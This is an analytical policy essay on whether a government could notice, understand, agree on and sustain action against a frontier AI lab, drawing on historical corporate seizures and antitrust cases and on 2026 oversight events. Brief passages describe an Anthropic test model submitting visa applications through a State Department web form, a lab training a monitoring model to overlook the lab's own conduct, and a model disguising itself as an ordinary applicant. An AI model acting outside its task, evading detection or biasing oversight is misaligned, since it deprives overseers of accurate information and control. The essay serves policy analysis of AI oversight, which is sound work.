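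A judge ruled in January 1945 that the law on wartime seizures didn't cover Montgomery Ward, a retailer. The Army stayed in its stores during the appeal, and a higher court sided with the government in June. Officers had more trouble with the company's managers, who refused to help them run the stores. Officials who occupied an AI lab could have the same problem.

On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills. He did not base the order on any specific statute, according to the headnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he relied on his general powers under "the Constitution and laws of the United States". A judge ruled against him after three weeks, and on 2 June the Supreme Court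 did the same by six votes to three.

Truman could lawfully have delayed the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, 25 days longer than the seizure lasted. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer*, he refused to use the act because he had opposed its passage. He also decided against asking Congress for a special law.

Roosevelt, by contrast, could cite a 1943 law that let the president seize facilities useful to the war effort. The steel companies' skill mattered much less than the legal basis the president chose. A president who seized a lab's data centre without a statute authorizing it would risk losing in court as Truman did, even if the lab had no legal help from its AI.

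### Microsoft, Google and Meta

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later the D.C. Circuit agreed that the company had illegally protected its monopoly but cancelled the break-up, partly because the judge had held no hearing on whether it was needed. It also took him off the case for talking to reporters. The new administration stopped seeking a break-up, and in November 2002 another judge approved a settlement that restricted how Microsoft treated its competitors.

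The Microsoft ruling still helps large technology firms. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had an illegal monopoly over some of the technology that places advertisements on websites. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX, as the Justice Department wanted. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she refused because the Microsoft decision requires a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly, and the government hadn't proved one. Distrust of Google wasn't enough either, according to quotations in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

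The likely delay also counted against a break-up. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that during the trial Brinkema doubted whether anyone could predict the market three to five years ahead. Google could probably have held up a sale for years by appealing, while rules on its conduct could take effect within a year.

The judge's order is closer to what a government might want from an AI lab. A monitor, helped by a technical committee, will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. This resembles an evaluator embedded in a lab, except that a court imposed the arrangement and Google can't simply end it. The order will last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted, and the monitor will have less power than the government asked for, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.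 The government sued in January 2023 and won the right to a monitor more than three and a half years later.

A different judge had ruled in August 2024 that Google also held an illegal monopoly in search. He later ordered Google to share search data with competitors but didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. The order took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to share any data, because a technical committee had yet to settle the terms or decide which companies qualified. Google wants the court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the data. Both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

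The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. In its appeal, the FTC argues that the judge should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the trial took place (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replied in August that it has no monopoly now because it competes with TikTok and YouTube (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia have backed the FTC (Tech Times, 2026, *Meta Antitrust Appeal*).

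If the judge was right about timing, a dominant firm can win in court by lasting until its market changes. Meta may also have been lucky that its competitor TikTok had avoided a ban by the time of the trial.

### The sale that TikTok mostly avoided

A 2024 law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 2025 to sell the app's US business or lose access to American app stores and web hosting. TikTok challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court, but President Trump then ordered the Justice Department every few months not to penalise the companies that kept the app running. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last deadline he had set.

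ByteDance kept 19.9% of TikTok's new US company, just under the law's 20% limit. *TikTok seals long-awaited deal to operate in US, averts nationwide ban* (Levine, 2026) reports that ByteDance also leases a copy of its recommendation algorithm to the US company and was expected to keep control of advertising and online shopping there. The law forbids any operational relationship between the two companies, including cooperation on the algorithm, but Congress let the president decide which sales qualify (CBS News, *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban*). The chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that most members didn't know the deal's inner workings.

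TikTok's 200 million American users probably helped it more than its lawyers did. Congress, the courts and the previous president had all sided against the company, but it needed only the support of Trump, who controlled enforcement. *The deal to secure TikTok's future in the US has finally closed* (Duffy, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "so happy to have helped in saving TikTok".

### States that courts don't restrain

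Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in 2003. His oil company, Yukos, had enough allies in parliament to hold up tax laws it disliked, and he was funding opposition parties. Police arrested his business partner in July and Khodorkovsky himself in October. The authorities then claimed billions of dollars in unpaid taxes, and in December 2004 they auctioned the company's main oil-producing subsidiary to pay the bill.

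Yukos tried to block the auction by filing for bankruptcy in Houston days beforehand. A Texas judge barred Western banks from financing a purchase, but the sale went ahead. An unknown company made the winning bid, and the state oil firm Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos ceased to exist in November 2007. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded its former shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

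China stopped Ant Group even faster. Ant owned the payment app Alipay and was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had to reorganise under closer supervision, and Ma gave up control in 2023. That July, regulators fined the company about $985 million, and a share buyback around the same time valued it at roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

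Comparing the two groups shows a difference in speed, though a smaller one than it first seems:

| | First serious damage to the firm | Final outcome | Could the firm still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia against Yukos | 4 months, when police arrested its head | Over 4 years | Hardly |
| China against Ant | 1 day | 32 months | Hardly |
| US antitrust cases in the table | Usually years | 4½ to 9 years | Yes |
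| US wartime seizures | 1 day or less | 55 days for steel, 18 months for Ward | Yes |

Russia and China took years to finish reorganising a large company, even without independent courts. Their advantages were that they could hurt a firm immediately, without first proving a case, and that nobody at home could reverse them. The possibility of reversal matters less to a firm that has already collapsed. US prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in March 2002 over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. Clients left, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

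Such states also face economic costs when they use their freedom to act. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in the crackdown after China halted Ant's listing. In February 2025, with the economy weaker, President Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a meeting meant to encourage private companies.

Weak courts do not guarantee that a state will prevail over a company. In 1995 the Russian government was so short of cash that it let favoured bankers acquire large stakes in state companies cheaply, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of Yukos for about $310 million. Several of these bankers then paid for much of President Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign. By 2003, when the government arrested Khodorkovsky, it had rising oil revenue and a popular president in firm control of the police. A company would have the best chance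 of dominating a government that was poor and divided.

### Fights that never started

The table omits disputes that governments chose to avoid. In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because a criminal charge might harm the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute, but his first statement is more useful evidence here because he was explaining why some cases are hard to bring. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had already made prosecutors more cautious about charging large firms.

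Counting only the fights a government chose to start can greatly exaggerate the power of the state. Suppose a government has 100 disputes with powerful firms. It starts a fight in the 20 that look easiest and wins 18 of them, a 90% success rate. If it would have won only 24 of the other 80, its success rate across all 100 would have been 42%.

A count of lawsuits and seizures also misses firms that give in before a fight begins, which has the opposite effect of making the state look weaker than it is. In 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nobody has counted either kind of missing case, so the table can't provide a probability that a state would beat an AI company. It does show that large states have beaten firms with huge incomes, political allies and even soldiers, once officials decided to act.

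The table also covers only firms that sold to the public or openly ruled territory, so it is a poor guide to a lab that hides its research lead.

### What these firms didn't have

None of these firms could think faster or better than the officials it faced, but several knew more than the government about something important. That is the closest historical parallel to an advantage in intelligence. The East India Company's officials had a knowledge of Indian politics that London lacked. Standard Oil had secret deals with railways, which federal investigators exposed shortly before the 1906 suit. Regulators spent years trying to work out what it cost AT&T to provide its services. Ant had credit data on hundreds of millions of borrowers.

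In each case the better-informed firm still lost, though its knowledge sometimes delayed the defeat. Hastings could fight wars for years because news of them took months to reach London. An AI company could have a much larger advantage, because it might know more than the government about the law, the officials and its own technology. There is no historical case of a firm with all three advantages.

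The firms also depended on people more than an automated lab might. The East India Company lost control when its soldiers rebelled, and arrests left Yukos without its leaders. If AI systems did most of a lab's work, fewer people could desert it or testify against it. The older firms' oil wells and telephone lines worked for any owner, but a seized lab might be of little use to officials without its staff.

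A dispute over inspecting a model or halting a training run would look more like the Ward seizure or the halt to Ant's listing than like an antitrust case. The government would want one particular act from the company and could use soldiers, police or a regulator's order to get it. States acted within days in both of those cases, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. Breaking up a company whose lead had made it too powerful would be more like the AT&T case, which took nine years. That would be far too slow if AI research were moving at several times its normal speed.

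## Whether a government would act in time

States have moved against firms within days when officials already knew what they wanted. With a frontier lab, officials might first have to find out that anything had changed. A full response has five steps:

1. Notice that a lab has a new capability or has caused an incident.
2. Understand how serious it is.
3. Agree on what to do.
4. Act.
5. Sustain the action until the danger has passed.

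The delays add up, so a government may take a year to respond even if it can close a building in an hour. The Commerce Department's June order covering two Anthropic models came three days after Anthropic released them, but the company could use them internally before the release.

### What a delay costs

One way to judge a delay is by how much AI improves in the meantime. Researchers often measure this by the longest task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that length doubles every four months, which is close to some recent estimates. IFP uses a slower figure of about seven months for software engineering. The table starts from an AI that can complete a task that would take a skilled person one eight-hour working day.

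| Response time | A delay of this length | Task length afterwards, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | From Anthropic's June launch to the Commerce order | 8 hours 8 minutes | 8 hours 5 minutes |
| 6 months | The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude | 2.8 working days | 1.8 working days |
| 15 months | From enactment of California's AB 2013 to its first day in force | 13 working days | 4.4 working days |
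| 5 years | The antitrust case against Meta | 131 working years | 1.5 working years |

A government that responds in three days loses almost nothing. At the faster rate, a six-month response allows a rise of about 2.8 times, and a five-year response allows fifteen doublings, a rise of almost 33,000 times. Projections five years ahead are very uncertain, because a modestly longer doubling time cuts the figure in the last row from 131 years to a year and a half.

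Task length does not measure political power. An AI that can finish programming jobs 2.8 times as long is not 2.8 times as good at persuading a senator, and it still has no legal authority. The table also leaves out the government's progress. If officials can buy the models that the lab uses, their tools also improve during the delay, and only the gap between the lab's tools and the government's matters.

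### Noticing

In 2026 the government mostly learned about incidents from the companies. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and the model had not broken into any system.

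The incident was harmless, but it is a useful test of whether a government would notice this kind of activity. The State Department had the May application on its own computers for more than four months, about one doubling time at the faster rate, before the company explained where it had come from. A model that tried to look like an ordinary applicant would be even harder to spot.

The government also relied on the companies for news about encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Anthropic had published four theoretical papers on the math behind two federal standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers (Mint, *Anthropic's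 AI research rattles encryption debate*). The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's security.

In this case the companies had good reason to disclose the discovery, because their own products need secure encryption. A lab in a dispute with the government could keep a similar discovery secret, and officials might learn of it only if someone used it or found it independently.

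### Understanding

CAISI, the office that is supposed to test frontier models for the government, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI planned to spend more than that on computing every two hours, on average, in 2026.

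The center also lost two directors, the first after only days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

IFP recommended that month that Congress give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and the labs directly. In June, a House committee had already advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even $84 million would pay for only about 15 hours of OpenAI's computing. But testing a model costs far less than building one, so the center could do useful work with that budget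 if it had access to the right models.

Money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on testing AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to check how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch it, a tester would have to read the whole record of the agent's actions, which takes much longer.

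The administration wants the center's work closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters think the center could gain influence and money.

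A shorter line to the president would let urgent findings arrive faster, since they would pass through fewer offices. IFP's proposal would get much of the same benefit by letting the center advise senior officials directly. Moving the center closer to the president would put at risk its ability to deliver unwelcome findings, and a quick report that leaves out bad news would be worse than a slow, complete one.

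### Agreeing

The executive branch has taken several positions on the labs at once. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves them to police themselves. News broke the next day that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI labs for possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon was still keeping Claude out of its systems.

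Trump responded with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it on 4 October, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute with Anthropic, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the group as apparently more concerned with US industry leadership than with regulating AI, which would mean Ferguson is helping to promote an industry that his agency is investigating.

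The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases and can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges. This could keep two offices from working against each other, but it also creates one place where a well-connected company could try to stop a case.

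Whether a divided government helps a company depends on how many officials have to agree. Suppose five bodies decide independently, each with a 60% chance of wanting to restrain a lab. The chance of action is about 8% if all five must consent and about 99% if any one can act alone. A new federal law is closer to the first case because it needs both chambers and usually the president, while a subpoena, a Commerce order or a state lawsuit is closer to the second. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws without needing Washington's agreement.

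A company can gain much more from an ally who can block government action than from one who can't. The Justice Department sided with xAI over its turbines, but the lawsuit continued because the NAACP could go on without the department's support. Anthropic's work with the National Security Agency has not led the Pentagon to lift its exclusion of the company. But an ally in the White House can block most federal measures at once, and TikTok benefited from having one.

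IFP wants the White House to give each agency a clear role in AI policy. That would shorten arguments over who is responsible, but a lab would then need to win over only one office on each matter. States and Congress would still be a check if that office gave in.

Officials could also reach some agreement in advance. IFP proposes that they specify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new applications of existing models. This would replace a long argument during a crisis with a narrower one about whether the lab had crossed a threshold. That can still be difficult to settle, as Anthropic and METR found when they assessed whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's own warning threshold.

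### Acting

The government's fastest actions in 2026 were often its weakest. On 9 October, a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies had to report and fix security incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force called this a national security obligation, but according to Aydogan, its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that hid an incident might not know what penalty it faced, and a judge might not know either.

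The accord has moved more slowly. The one-page document calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called it morally binding. When the companies signed it, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

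Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. The commitments were still voluntary, and a company could meet every deadline and still have no finished outside audit four months after the signing, which is about one doubling at the faster rate.

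The accord gives each company a large say over its own supervision. The Associated Press reports that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or use none at all. A company that wanted to hide a lead could choose an auditor with a narrow assignment. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

The FTC can force a company to hand over internal records, which the accord cannot, but its process is slower. It began its inquiry in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives. Press coverage up to early December mentions no later step against the two labs. The inquiry is also limited to harm to consumers, so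 it might not cover a model that a lab used only internally.

Public opinion would support faster action. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Trump has nevertheless refused to slow the industry down.

The Super Intelligence Force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That is quick for a new government body, but 120 days is also almost exactly one doubling time.

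### Sustaining

A government can act quickly and then back down. The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, and Texas resumed permits within two months of halting them. An order stopping a lab's research would have to last much longer if the research itself were the danger, and pressure to lift it would grow as customers, investors and allied officials complained.

Competition with China would probably weaken such an order fastest. Trump has cited it as the reason not to slow AI development. A president who halted the leading American lab would want to know whether Chinese labs were using the time to catch up, and so far he has few ways to find out. In September, the two countries discussed an emergency mechanism for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead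 of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication had relied largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

IFP recommends using the talks with China to develop shared guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. It also wants a consortium of government and industry to build a data center whose work outsiders could fully verify. These tools could let a government maintain a halt for longer because it could show that rivals had halted too. They would take years to build, so they would help only if work began well before the crisis.

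Officials also leave. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, stepped down in 2026, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. A company can sometimes outlast a policy by waiting for the people behind it to leave, as Microsoft did when a new administration stopped seeking its break-up. It can also lose friendly officials to turnover.

### AI on the government's side

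If AI can speed up a company's lawyers and researchers, it can also speed up the officials watching the company. An AI system could read a lab's incident logs overnight, compare its electricity use with its declared training runs, and run thousands of tests on a new model. It would help officials most with noticing and understanding what the lab is doing.

AI would help a government much less with agreeing on a response than with noticing and understanding a problem. Suppose a government needs three months to notice a problem, three to understand it and six to agree on a response. If AI cut each of the first two steps to a week, the whole process would still take about six and a half months. Ministers can read an AI's summary of the options in an hour, but they may still disagree because they want different things.

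Cost is another obstacle. If the testing center had 50 evaluators and each used $600 of computing a day, about as much as OpenAI's median researcher does, the computing would cost $7.5 million over 250 working days, three quarters of the center's current yearly budget.

A government that buys its AI from a lab depends on that lab for the tools it would use to check the lab. The lab could refuse to supply newer versions during a dispute, or train a model to overlook certain things about the lab. Buying from several labs would reduce this risk, as using several suppliers does for other government work. Competing labs would also have an incentive to find each other's faults, though officials would need to check those accusations.

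None of this is enough if one lab is far ahead. The government would be using the second-best model in the world to check the best one, so it would still need early access to the best model, which it can demand as a condition of permits.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The government could also own part of the labs. OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving it between 1% and 5% of the company's shares to start a Public Wealth Fund that would pass some of the gains from AI to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the two sides had discussed the plan for more than a year. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Reuters in July that the company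 had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

A wider version of the plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have six companies each give the government 5% of their shares. Steven Hill and John Menke calculate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that these shares would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of them each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke support the idea but want a permanent fund, like Norway's, instead of one that the Treasury would gradually use up.

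The Trump administration already has practice taking stakes in companies. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts government stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chip maker Intel, where the government owns about 10% but has no board seat. In December, Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia.

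Ordinary shares would give the government little control over a lab. An owner of 5% can vote at shareholder meetings and collect dividends, but can't inspect an unreleased model or stop a training run. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives more control because it lets officials veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in a lab could include the right to see internal models and to pause training for a fixed time. Officials could then act under a contract the lab had already signed, without having to find a suitable statute during a dispute.

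Ownership also gives the government a reason not to act. If investors valued OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, the figure the company has reportedly been seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the public fund $14 billion on paper, or 1,400 times the testing center's yearly budget. Citizens who received payments from the fund would also have a reason to oppose the rule. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute worries that the government would favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors.

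A public stake in a frontier AI company would give the government a direct financial interest in it, in addition to the general dependence on business investment that Charles Lindblom described. This would probably slow the third step, agreement. A company might offer a stake partly for that reason, although OpenAI's stated aim of sharing the gains is also a plausible motive.

Congress may settle the matter first. The administration made its deals without congressional approval, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* cites analysts who say many of them rest on untested legal authority. DeHaven expects the new Democratic majority to investigate the government's equity stakes in 2027.

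### Forecasts of a state takeover

Some writers think a slow start by the government matters little, because it will eventually take control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US national security state would take charge of the most advanced AI in some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or protect it from foreign spies. He also pointed to early 2020, when the US government largely ignored Covid-19 for weeks and then quickly spent trillions of dollars.

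The comparison with Covid-19 supports the argument that a government can agree quickly once the danger is obvious. But people could see hospitals filling up, whereas a company's research lead might cause no visible emergency until the company used it. The July attack on Hugging Face was visible, and the White House responded less than three months later with a voluntary accord.

Other events in 2026 fit his forecast better. An intelligence chief and a Pentagon official now have leading roles in federal AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. But by early December the government had announced no project of its own to build frontier AI, and it would need to change course sharply to have one by 2027.

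Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argues that governments will find quieter ways to control AI than taking over the companies. The informal request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 fits his argument. Quiet control can be quick, but it does little about a capability officials haven't noticed.

Open nationalisation would deal with the first two steps directly, because officials would run the lab and could see its models. Charles Jennings, a former AI company executive, called for it in Politico in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a partial version, which Hill and Menke describe as a 50% tax on AI companies' shares. But a takeover could drive away the researchers the government needed, and it would give the president the same exclusive access that makes a private lab worrying.

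Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, opposes central control of AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that bans and pauses are largely futile because many countries would not give up AI while their adversaries developed it. He wanted the US government to make sure it had the same technology as its rivals.

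His argument is strong against a long national halt, which would be hard to sustain. It is weaker against a power to inspect a single lab or stop one training run for a few weeks, since competing American labs would keep working. Congress could write such a power into law with a time limit and quick court review, so officials would have less to agree on when they needed to use it.
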